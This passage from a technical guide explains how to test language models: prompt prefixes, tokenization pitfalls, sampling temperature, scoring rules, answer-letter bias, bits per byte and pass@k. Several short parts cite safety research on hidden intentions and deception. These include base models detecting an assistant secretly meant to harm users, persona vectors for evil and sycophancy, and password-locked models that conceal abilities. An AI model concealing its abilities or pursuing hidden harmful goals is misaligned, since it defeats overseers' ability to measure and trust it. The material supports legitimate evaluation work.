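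*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) adds that the model, like an improvising performer, doesn't start with a fixed character. At each point it can continue as any of a range of characters that fit the text so far, and the range narrows as the text grows. Two samples from the same short prefix can therefore have quite different implied authors. Other writers call the model a simulator and its characters simulacra, by analogy with the laws of physics and the things that obey them. On that view, an exam failure belongs to the character, and the tester should try a prefix with a more capable character before attributing the failure to the model.

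The rival view is that models are predictors, and predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. A chemist writing up an experiment copies the result from an instrument, but a model predicting that result has to infer it from the description of the experiment. Training neither limits the model to the author's abilities nor guarantees that it has them. A wrong continuation can therefore mean that the model accurately imitated an ignorant author or that it failed to imitate an expert.

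In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the same distinction with a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. A tester can partly separate these cases by changing the implied author. If the error disappears when the prompt is written as a chemistry textbook, the model had learned the correct boiling point. If the error persists across several expert documents, it is more likely that the model had not learned it.

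Newer experiments support parts of the implied-author account. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) searched OLMo-3-7B's activations for directions that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. Base models don't follow system prompts, so the researchers wrote character descriptions instead ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and asked what Alex would do after finding a neighbour's wallet. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding them to the finished assistant's activations still changed its behaviour. Humour developed much more slowly and had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

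In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) used implied authors to identify the source of a text. A post-trained OLMo model wrote sequences of numbers under a hidden instruction to love either owls or trains. Amram then computed how likely the base model was to produce each sequence after a header describing an owl-loving assistant and after one describing a train-loving assistant. Summed over 30 sequences, this comparison ranked an owl set above a train set 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model that wrote the numbers scored 61% when asked directly which assistant had written them. On ordinary advice, the base model scored 94% at distinguishing an assistant that secretly wished to harm the user from one with no hidden instruction.

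So one sentence about the author changed the probabilities of text with no obvious connection to that sentence. The signal from a single sequence was weak, at 62%, and the method failed to distinguish a secretly harmful assistant from a secretly friendly one by their numbers. Amram also had to know which descriptions to compare.

Describing a particular person works much less well. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) took transcripts of psychology experiments and put before each one a short interview giving facts about the participant, such as age, nationality and education. This made almost no difference to how well models predicted the participant's choices. An implied author can change the kind of text a model writes without making the model good at predicting one individual.

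### Faults in the prefix

Many faults occur at the end of the prefix. In training text, the token after "A:" usually begins with a space, as in " Columbia". If the tester leaves a space after "A:", the tokenizer may make that space a separate token. The next token then has to be "Columbia" without its space, a sequence that is rare in training text, so the output may be strange for reasons unrelated to the question.

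A prefix that ends partway through a word causes the same trouble. The tokens for "Colum" seldom come before "bia" in training, because the tokenizer normally keeps the whole word together. The simplest remedy is to end the prefix on a complete word or punctuation mark and delete any trailing space. Software can also remove the prefix's last token and restrict the model to replacement tokens that begin with the deleted characters. To score supplied text, Amram tokenized the prefix and response together, so that words were split as in ordinary text, and counted only the response tokens. If a token spans the boundary, the tester needs a fixed rule for which side it belongs to.

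Order can also change results. Amram's comparison models had to choose between two candidate descriptions, and in an earlier version of the paper they did not see both orders. After Amram corrected this, they told owl-loving from eagle-loving number sequences about as well as the base model did. That task had been the paper's main example, and Amram replaced it. The order of solved examples matters too, because three "yes" answers in a row at the end make another "yes" more likely. Testers can shuffle the examples for each question and use each answer equally often.

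A prefix can also reveal the answer. If it contains four solved examples whose answers are all between 1740 and 1770, a model that wasn't trained on Columbia's founding year could still guess 1754. Multiple-choice examples with the answers A, B, C and D, in that order, suggest that the next answer is A. To check for this, the tester can replace the real question with an empty or meaningless one and keep everything else. If the right answer is still more likely than chance, the prefix is revealing it.

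### How much the wording matters

Formatting changes that a person would hardly notice can greatly change a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only details such as capitalization, spacing and the separators between fields. Llama 2 13B's scores on the same task differed by up to 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats.

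Later measurements with other models still find large effects. *Out of Style* (2025) changed the formality of questions given to systems that look up documents before answering. On the PopQA questions, Llama 3.1 70B's score fell 44%, from 0.47 to 0.26, and Qwen2.5 72B's fell 42%. Gemma 2 27B's score fell only 14%, and almost not at all on another question set. The search step also received the reworded questions and caused some of the loss, so these figures overstate how sensitive the language models are on their own.

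*Lost in Translation* (2026) found that less fluent prompts received worse answers. A prompt's content and mechanics mattered more than its vocabulary. The implied-author account predicts something like this, since clumsy questions on the web may attract poorer answers, but unclear prompts are also harder to understand.

Some choices matter less. When Lin and colleagues replaced all three of URIAL's examples, Mistral 7B's average grade changed from 4.63 to 4.64. This suggests that the choice of examples mattered little, but both sets had the same carefully designed style, and an average over 1,000 varied instructions can hide changes on individual ones.

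Testers should therefore write several reasonable wordings before seeing any results and report the results for all of them. Suppose a model answers 400 questions under each of five wordings and scores 71%, 64%, 78%, 52% and 70%. The mean is 67%. The standard error from having only 400 questions is about 2.4 points, while the standard deviation between wordings is nearly 10. A report that gave only "78%, plus or minus 2" would leave out the main source of uncertainty. If the purpose is to find the model's best performance, the tester can choose the best wording on one set of questions and report its score on another, because choosing it on the test questions would favor wordings that did well on them by chance.

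### What carries over to post-trained models

A post-trained model takes instructions directly, so the tester can ask for a founding year in four digits and expect to get one. The chat template supplies the document for the model to continue, and the model usually ends its own reply. Examples still help when the format is unusual or the standard is hard to describe, but the tester can still run into problems with order, leaks and wording. Trailing spaces still matter when the tester writes the start of the reply.

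Mistakes in earlier text can also mislead post-trained models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured how often models solved spatial reasoning problems with and without errors in the conversation. When the errors were in the assistant's earlier turns, GPT-4.1's success rate on a problem without errors hardly predicted its success rate with them (correlation 0.13). The correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so initial confidence protects some models much more than others.

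Base models are usually better than post-trained models at predicting what people would do. Binz and colleagues collected transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability that models gave to each person's actual responses. Post-trained models did worse than their base versions in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training. But within the Qwen family, the gap from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. Post-training can also improve prediction. Centaur, a model trained further on human responses, predicted people better than the model it was built from, even on new tasks.

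*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) found the same advantage in games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. The chat template does not seem to explain it. Base models won five comparisons against post-trained models for every one they lost when both received identical plain text, and they did as well when both received the chat template. However, base models needed a structured transcript, because they gave very little probability to any valid move when prompted in natural language.

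The post-trained models were better at predicting the first round of these games, before the players had any history to react to. *SimBench* (2025) found a similar pattern in surveys, where base models were more accurate on questions that divided people and instruction-tuned models were more accurate on questions where most people agreed.

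## Sampling a continuation or scoring a given one

Once the prefix is ready, the tester can sample or score. Sampling means letting the model continue the text and reading the result. Scoring means supplying a continuation and computing the probability the model assigns to it, without generating any text. For the question about Columbia University, a tester could sample 100 answers and count how many contain "1754", or add "1754" to the prefix and compute its probability.

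Sampling a 200-token reply takes 200 runs of the network, while scoring a supplied text of the same length takes only one. For this reason, *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) proposes scored versions of generative benchmarks as a shortcut.

Scoring gives the probability of one exact string, while sampling can also turn up wordings the tester didn't think of. Suppose a model names Darwin in 90 of 100 samples, with "Charles Darwin" in 50, "Darwin" alone in 25 and "Charles Robert Darwin" in 15. Scoring "Charles Darwin" would give about 0.5, and the tester would have to think of the other wordings and score them too. However, scoring can measure probabilities too small to estimate from a practical number of samples, such as the probability of reproducing a long training passage. Testers often have to sample because few chat APIs score supplied text.

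### Temperature and top-p

Temperature changes how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before applying softmax:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Top-p sampling then removes unlikely tokens. It ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those to add up to 1. The table applies both to three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0.

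| Setting | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely, and software treats a temperature of zero as greedy decoding, which always picks that token. In the last row, the first two tokens' probabilities add up to 0.910, which passes the 0.9 threshold, so the third token can never appear.

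An older method, top-k sampling, keeps a fixed number of tokens. With top-p, the number varies with the text so far. It might be one after "The capital of France is" and hundreds after "She opened the".

### Why the likeliest text can repeat itself

Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, works badly for long texts. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 the openings of web pages and had it write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the passages ended with a phrase that occurred at least three times in a row, compared with 0.28% of human-written passages.

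Each time a phrase repeats, the model gives it a higher probability of repeating again. Holtzman and colleagues found this effect with the vast majority of phrases they tried, even random ones. Greedy decoding can get stuck in the resulting loop because it never picks the less likely token that would break it.

People also don't write the text a language model rates most likely. GPT-2's perplexity was 12.38 on human text but 1.50 on its own greedy output. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious.

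Sampling from all the tokens stopped the repetition but made the text incoherent, with a perplexity of 22.73. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and their small probabilities add up. If unsuitable tokens have 2% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage has less than a 2% chance of avoiding them all. Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling to exclude these unlikely tokens. With p at 0.95, the perplexity was 13.13 and 0.36% of passages ended in loops, both close to the human figures.

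*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why discarding low-probability tokens works. Softmax gives some probability even to tokens that could never come next. The paper proves that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that all the remaining tokens are possible.

Loops still occur in models much newer than GPT-2 that reason before answering. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), a model at low temperature keeps returning to the same one or two lines of reasoning. Raising the temperature makes this rarer but doesn't correct the learning errors behind it. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models. A tester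 who sets the temperature to zero to get tidy results may therefore be measuring loops.

### How the settings change a measured rate

Suppose the third token in the table opens a harmful reply and the other two open refusals. In 1,000 samples, a tester should expect about 90 harmful replies at temperature 1, 16 at temperature 0.5, and none with top-p at 0.9 or with greedy decoding. Each figure is correct for a service that uses those settings, so a tester who wants to know what users will see should copy the service's settings. Temperature 1 without top-p is better for finding rare behaviour, because top-p can remove it.

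Greedy decoding can also hide an ability. Suppose a model can begin a solution in three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first leads to a wrong answer while the other two lead to the right one. Greedy decoding always takes the first and fails, while sampling at temperature 1 succeeds 60% of the time.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, found many questions like this. They tested four models on code, maths and questions about what characters in a story believe, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. At temperature zero, a model either always solves a question or never does. As the temperature rose, success fell on the questions the model had always solved, while on the others it rose to a single peak and then fell. For a common group of fairly easy questions, the peak was just above zero, so a little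 randomness was enough to move the model off its wrong default answer.

The best temperature also differed from question to question. Under pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, the best mixture of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k. Choosing a single temperature to suit k achieved much of that gain.

Averages over many questions can hide this. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), four models answered 1,094 questions at temperatures 0 and 1, and the share of questions with complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model. At temperature 1, a model might get half the questions right 60% of the time and the other half right 40% of the time. At temperature 0, the same model might always get the first half right and the second half wrong, and its average would still be 50%.

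Temperature matters more when a test measures variety. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) measures how closely a model's outputs follow a target distribution, and all three models in its temperature experiment matched it more closely at higher temperatures. The smallest, Ministral-3 3B, did best at 1.0 on code and 1.2 on text. For weaker models, the extra randomness also tended to produce more outputs that the target distribution didn't allow.

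Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical results from a hosted model. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gives two reasons. The server processes requests in batches, and many models send each token through only some of their parameters. Both can change the calculation slightly between runs, which is enough to reverse a close choice between two tokens.

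### How many samples a rate needs

If a behaviour appears in a share p of n independent samples, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 30 cases in 100 samples, this gives 30% plus or minus 9 points, or 21% to 39%. The tester needs four times as many samples to halve the width of this interval. Miller (2024) makes the general case for reporting such uncertainty, which model comparisons often leave out, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

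The formula fails for rare behaviour. With 3 cases in 300 samples, its lower limit is below zero, whereas an exact binomial calculation gives an interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. With no cases, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the behaviour never happens.

If 300 samples contain no cases, the tester can still put an upper bound on the true rate. If the rate is r, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when r is 0.99%, so the upper 95% bound is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of samples approximates this bound, giving 0.1% for 3,000 samples with no cases and 0.01% for 30,000.

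These bounds apply only to the prompts and settings tested, so 300 samples from one prompt give no bound for other prompts. Drawing 10 samples from each of 30 prompts tests more prompts, but the 300 samples are no longer independent. In the extreme case, where each prompt either always or never produces the behaviour, the tester has only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of dangerous prompts is 9.5%. With a fixed number of samples, testing more prompts is usually better than repeating each one more often, unless the question is about one particular prompt.

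### Adding up a score

To score a text, the tester appends it to the prefix, runs the network and adds up the log-probabilities of the text's tokens, but not the prefix's. The network's output at each position gives probabilities for the next token, so a program that reads them one position too late will return plausible but meaningless numbers.

The sum gives the probability that the continuation begins with the supplied text, so a score for "Paris" also counts continuations such as "Paris, Texas". To score "Paris" as a complete answer, the tester should add whatever ends the answer, such as a line break, to the supplied text.

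You can check a score against samples drawn at temperature 1 without top-p. A text with a log-probability of −2.2 has a probability of 0.11, so about 11 in 100 samples should begin with it. If none do, the setup probably has a mistake.

### Correcting for length

Testers often score several answers to find which one a model makes most likely. The answers usually differ in length, and every extra token lowers the sum of the log-probabilities. Suppose a short answer has two tokens with log-probabilities of −1.0 and −1.2, and a long answer has four tokens at −0.7 each. The short answer scores higher by sum (−2.2 against −2.8), but the long answer scores higher by mean per token (−0.7 against −1.1).

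The sum of the token log-probabilities is the log-probability of the whole answer. The model would write the short answer 11% of the time and the long one 6%. Taking the mean instead removes the penalty for length but can favor answers padded with predictable tokens. After "United States of", for example, the token "America" is nearly certain, so including it raises the mean without making the answer more correct.

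Two other corrections are common. One divides the sum by the number of characters in the answer, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The other starts with the same sum and subtracts the answer's log-probability after a neutral prefix, such as "Answer:" without a question. The difference, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much the question raised the answer's probability. In the table, the short answer has 10 characters and the long one has 20. Their log-probabilities without the question are −5.2 and −4.8, respectively.

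| Rule | Short answer | Long answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −2.2 | −2.8 | Short |
| Mean per token | −1.1 | −0.7 | Long |
| Mean per character | −0.22 | −0.14 | Long |
| PMI | 3.0 | 2.0 | Short |

No rule is best on every test. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) compared several rules on GPT-3. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the largest GPT-3 scored 33.2% with the sum, 43.8% with the mean per token and 58.0% with PMI. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best ending for a passage, the mean per token did best with 77.2% and PMI did worst with 53.5%. The tester should choose the rule, like the wording, before seeing the results.

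### One answer in many wordings

PMI was meant to solve a problem that arises when probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only "whirlpool bath" is sensible. But a language model spreads probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. "Whirlpool bath" may then get less probability than "puddle", so the model could get the question wrong even though it gives a high probability to another wording of the right answer.

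The same can happen with familiar facts. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" got the higher probability. PMI helps because it divides by each answer's usual probability, which corrects for strings like "whirlpool bath" and "U.S. of A." being rare in any context.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that this competition can't change the result if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose the options "puddle" and "whirlpool bath" have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, which leaves 0.15 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to "bathtub" and were added to "whirlpool bath", the total would be 0.40, and "puddle" would still win.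 But if the two options have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the other 0.97 could easily reverse the order. So testers should add up the probabilities of the listed options before attributing an error to the wording.

### Answer letters and the OLMES standard

Another way to avoid the problem is to list the options in the prompt and score only their letters. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) illustrates the difference with a question about which safety equipment keeps out mould spores. With full-text scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester scores "breathing mask" against the other three answers. With letter scoring, the prompt also lists all four answers, and the tester scores "B" against "A", "C" and "D". Letters have the same length and no synonyms, but the model must be able to match each letter to its option.

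Small and partly trained models often can't answer multiple-choice questions by letter. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared scoring the answer's letter with scoring its full text on 15 base models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models scored near chance with letters but above chance with full text. One model, OLMo-7B-0424, began to manage the letter format only after about 400 billion tokens of training. Strong models did better with letters. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with full text.

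Published scores are therefore hard to compare. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B scored almost the same with full-text scoring, 59.4% and 60.2%. When scored on answer letters, they got 67.6% and 78.6%. A reader who didn't know the format could conclude that the newer model was no better, or that Llama 3 8B had improved by 18 points.

Gu and colleagues proposed OLMES, short for Open Language Model Evaluation Standard, to fix these choices in advance. It prescribes the exact wording of the prompt and five hand-picked examples whose answers are balanced among the letters. It also puts a space before each letter in the list of choices, so that the letter is the same token there as in the answer. If a test has more than 1,500 questions, the tester uses a fixed random sample of 1,000. For full-text scoring, OLMES specifies how to normalize the scores on each test, such as by character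 count for HellaSwag and by PMI for OpenBookQA. The tester runs both formats and reports the higher score.

Reporting the higher score lets researchers follow a model from early training, when only scoring the full answer text works, to the end, when scoring the answer letters works better. It also slightly favours lucky results. A model that guesses on 1,000 four-option questions would average 25%, but the higher of two independent guessing scores would average nearly 26%. That difference hardly matters for a model that scores 80%, but it does for one that may be no better than chance. OLMES covers only multiple-choice tests of base models, so it doesn't specify how to test an assistant's written answers.

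### Bias towards a letter

A model may favour a letter regardless of which option it labels. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 70B Chat opinion questions, each preceded by an example of the format that ended "Answer: C". C was then the most likely letter about 85% of the time. When the prompt instead told the model to start with a single letter, C was the most likely 32.1% of the time.

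To correct for a model's preference for certain positions, testers usually ask each question several times with the options in different orders and average the probability of each option's text. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) measured the benefit in small models whose weights contained about as much noise as 4-bit compression would add. Averaging over four orders raised accuracy from 38.6% to 45.4% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and from 50.0% to 57.0% in one with 1.7 billion. With the greater noise of 3-bit compression, both models scored near 25% whether one order or four were used, because averaging can't recover an answer the model doesn't have.

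### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Letter scoring usually covers only the first token of the reply. A base model given several examples will probably start with a letter, but an assistant may start with "Sure" or a refusal. In that case, the tester's program still picks the most likely of A, B, C and D, even though the model would rarely start with any of them.

Wang and colleagues compared the first-token choice with the written answer in six post-trained models. They used a classifier to identify the choice in each written answer, and it agreed with human labels 99% of the time. On a set of opinion questions, Llama 2 7B Chat's first-token choice differed from its written answer in 66.2% of cases, partly because the model often refused. The figure for the 70B version was 13.3%.

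The first-token choice and the written answer also differed on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge in 57 subjects. For Llama 2 7B, they disagreed 51.4% of the time, and accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer. For Mixtral 8x7B, they disagreed only 9.0% of the time, and accuracy was almost the same, at 65.9% and 66.3%.

Llama 2 7B refused every question in moral scenarios, one of the MMLU subjects. Its written answers therefore scored zero, while first-token scoring still produced an accuracy figure. Zero is the right score if the tester wants to know what a user would get, but it doesn't show what the model would have answered if it hadn't refused.

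In five of the six models, written answers also changed less when Wang and colleagues shuffled the options. *Look at the Text* (2024) confirmed that written answers are more robust to changes in the prompt, except in a model whose first-token answers already matched its written ones. These models are old, and newer ones follow format instructions better. But first-token scoring has a more basic problem with models that reason before answering, because the score leaves out the reasoning that leads to the answer.

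Testers can check for the problem by adding up the probabilities of all the answer letters. The first token is probably a fair guide if the total is 0.95, but if it is 0.05, testers should sample replies and read them.

### Bits per byte

Scores can also compare how well two models predict a whole text. If the models have different tokenizers, the usual alternative to perplexity divides by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text:

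bits per byte = −log₂ p(text) / number of bytes

An English letter or a space takes one byte, so " lamp on the", with its leading space, takes 12. In the earlier example, two models both gave these words a probability of 0.09 but had perplexities of 2.23 and 1.49. The negative base-2 logarithm of 0.09 is 3.47, so both models correctly get the same score of 3.47 / 12 = 0.29 bits per byte, where lower is better.

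*Objective vs. Search* (2026) calls bits per byte directly comparable across tokenizers because the number of bytes depends only on the text. Schaeffer and Koyejo object that the tokenizer still affects the result. Take two untrained networks that give every token the same probability. If the first has a vocabulary of 256 single bytes, each token takes 8 bits, so it scores 8 bits per byte. If the second has 65,536 tokens that average 4 bytes each, each token takes 16 bits, so it scores 4 bits per byte. The second scores better because its tokenizer's makers chose common strings from real text. On English web pages, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

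Bits per byte measures how well a tokenizer and a network together predict a text. It doesn't separate the network's contribution from the tokenizer's, and Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can separate them without giving up another desirable property, such as giving identical predictions identical scores. It also doesn't make scores comparable across languages, since a Hindi character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

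Lower bits per byte don't always mean better answers either. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared bits per byte on four tests with scores on those tests, using models with the same layers and training documents but 85 different tokenizers. The correlation was −0.30 on school maths problems, where −1 would be perfect, and +0.02 on a grammar test. The scores varied little more between tokenizers than between repeated runs, which would weaken any correlation. But the grammar test had the weakest correlation even though it was the least noisy of the four.

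They explain the gap by splitting the bits needed to encode the right answer into two parts. The first depends on how likely the model is to give any of the listed options, and the second on how likely it is to choose the right one among them. Suppose one model gives the right option a probability of 0.04 and three wrong ones 0.02 each, while another gives them 0.4 and 0.2. The right answer takes 4.6 bits in the first model and 1.3 in the second. The 3.3-bit difference comes entirely from the first part. Among the four options, both models put 40% on the right one, so their accuracy is identical. In 49 released models, most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers came from the first part, which has no effect on accuracy.

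### Which method tracks ability

For small models in development, scoring the correct answer can be more informative than counting right answers. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with 150 million parameters ranked 25 collections of training text in the same order as models with 1 billion. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the small and large models agreed on which was better.

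The average over 30 tests predicted the right order for 77.0% of pairs when scored with the usual measures, such as accuracy, and for 83.7% when scored with bits per byte on the correct answers. On school maths problems, the same change raised the figure from 46.0% to 76.7%. Small models solve almost none of these problems, so their accuracy is mostly noise, but the probability they give to the correct solution still improves with better training text. The change also raised the 30-test average's ratio of signal (the spread between models) to noise (the variation between late checkpoints of one model) from 10.0 to 31.5.

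*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the likelihood of reference solutions could predict how often larger models would solve problems. These results don't contradict Schaeffer and Koyejo's, because Schaeffer and Koyejo varied the tokenizer, while Heineman and colleagues varied the training text. Bits per byte is therefore a better guide to progress within one family of models than to differences between families.

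For a finished model, written answers are the better evidence. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5 7B write its own answers to hard maths problems and checked them with a program. They measured how well other methods agreed with that check, problem by problem, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

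| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Small model compares the written answer with the correct one | 0.97 |
| Large model judges the written answer without the correct one | 0.72 |
| Model marks each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Likeliest answer by full-text score | 0.07 |

The score in the last row is almost unrelated to whether the model could solve the problem. This is probably because the model needs to work through such a problem before answering, and scoring gives it no chance to. The relationship might be stronger for simple facts.

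Multiple choice mostly erred in the other direction, with 85% of its errors giving credit for problems the model couldn't solve. The options contain clues. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick answers without seeing the questions, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would get 10%. When they removed the options from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy dropped by more than 20 points across the models they tested, and the models' ranking changed.

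It can also be easier to recognise a wrong answer than to avoid writing one. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests whether models can write text that fits a past period, used poor answers written by models as wrong options in a multiple-choice test. All the reasoning models could reject their own earlier mistakes. The researchers therefore decided against multiple choice, because they wanted to know what models would write.

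Written answers also have limits. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half their questions, because many made no sense without the options or had several correct answers. They also didn't test whether the grader would wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers at once.

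## Testing what a model can do

A score depends on the prefix, the sampling settings and the grader as well as on the model. To say what the model can do, a tester has to try to get its best performance (elicitation) and then rule out explanations for success that don't involve the ability being tested.

### From continuations to a claim

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a base model can fix bugs in short programs, and has 400 faulty programs with automatic tests. The tester defines success before seeing any output; for example, a fix might count only if the program passes all its tests on the model's first attempt, within 1,000 tokens. The tester then writes a plain baseline prefix, such as the faulty program followed by the comment "Corrected version:", and keeps it unchanged so that improvements can be measured against it.

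To improve on the baseline, the tester sets aside 100 of the programs and uses only those to try adding solved examples, changing the wording or temperature, and letting the model reason before it answers. The final score has to come from other programs, because luck can inflate the best score on these 100. If 20 prefixes all had a true success rate of 40% and their errors were independent, the highest score among them on 100 programs would be about 49%.

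The tester then runs the baseline and the best prefix on the other 300 programs. Suppose the model fixes 22% with the baseline and 41% with the best prefix. The tester also gives the best prefix to a control, a model that lacks the ability, such as an early checkpoint trained on hardly any code. If the control fixes 6%, guessing and clues in the prefix can explain only a small part of the 41%. If the control fixes 35%, most of the model's fixes probably didn't require the ability.

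The result shows only that, with this prefix and one attempt, the model fixes about 41% of programs like these, plus or minus 6 points. The model may have seen the programs and their fixes in training, and checking for that requires a separate test.

### Why failure proves less than success

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if it does so with at least one reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. To translate French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

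Success with one reasonable prompt is enough to show that a model has an ability, but no tester can show that a model lacks one, because nobody can try every reasonable prompt. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a problem with the same prompt, its true success rate with that prompt is probably below 1.2%, but it might succeed half the time with a different one.

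Even testing the parts of a task separately can lead a tester to conclude wrongly that a model can't do one of them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained small models on two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Some of the models never practised the addition by itself but saw 300 worked problems that combined it with the other operation. When Qu asked these models for the addition alone, they got it right at most 1% of the time, even though they sometimes did it correctly inside a longer problem.

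### Counting many attempts

A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts has some ability to solve it, but a single attempt will usually miss it. Pass@k allows for this by counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Drawing exactly k samples gives a noisy result, so testers usually draw a larger number n, count the correct ones c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

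where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this estimator in 2021 for tests of programming.

Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 samples right on one problem and the tester wants to estimate pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten samples, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only wrong answers. The chance of picking five wrong answers is 56/252, or about 0.22, so pass@5 is about 0.78. To score a whole test, the tester averages pass@5 over all the problems.

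Over many repeats of the experiment, the results from the first formula would average out to the true pass@5. A seemingly simpler method is to calculate 1 − 0.8⁵ from the measured success rate of 20%, which gives 0.67. Estimates made this way are too low on average, because a rate measured from ten samples is uncertain.

When k is large, a model can also succeed by luck. The answers in AIME, an American school maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 23% chance of producing the correct answer at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Solutions to programming problems are much harder to guess, because the code has to pass several tests. Pass@k also doesn't measure what a user would get, since the user would still have to find the correct answer among the k attempts.

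### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers have used pass@k to argue about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. If reinforcement learning adds no new abilities, testers can find everything the trained model will be able to do by sampling the base model enough times.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning capacity. In one experiment, they trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition maths problems with GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. They tested the trained model on 821 other problems.

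| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with models of up to 32 billion parameters and on programming and visual problems. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23.

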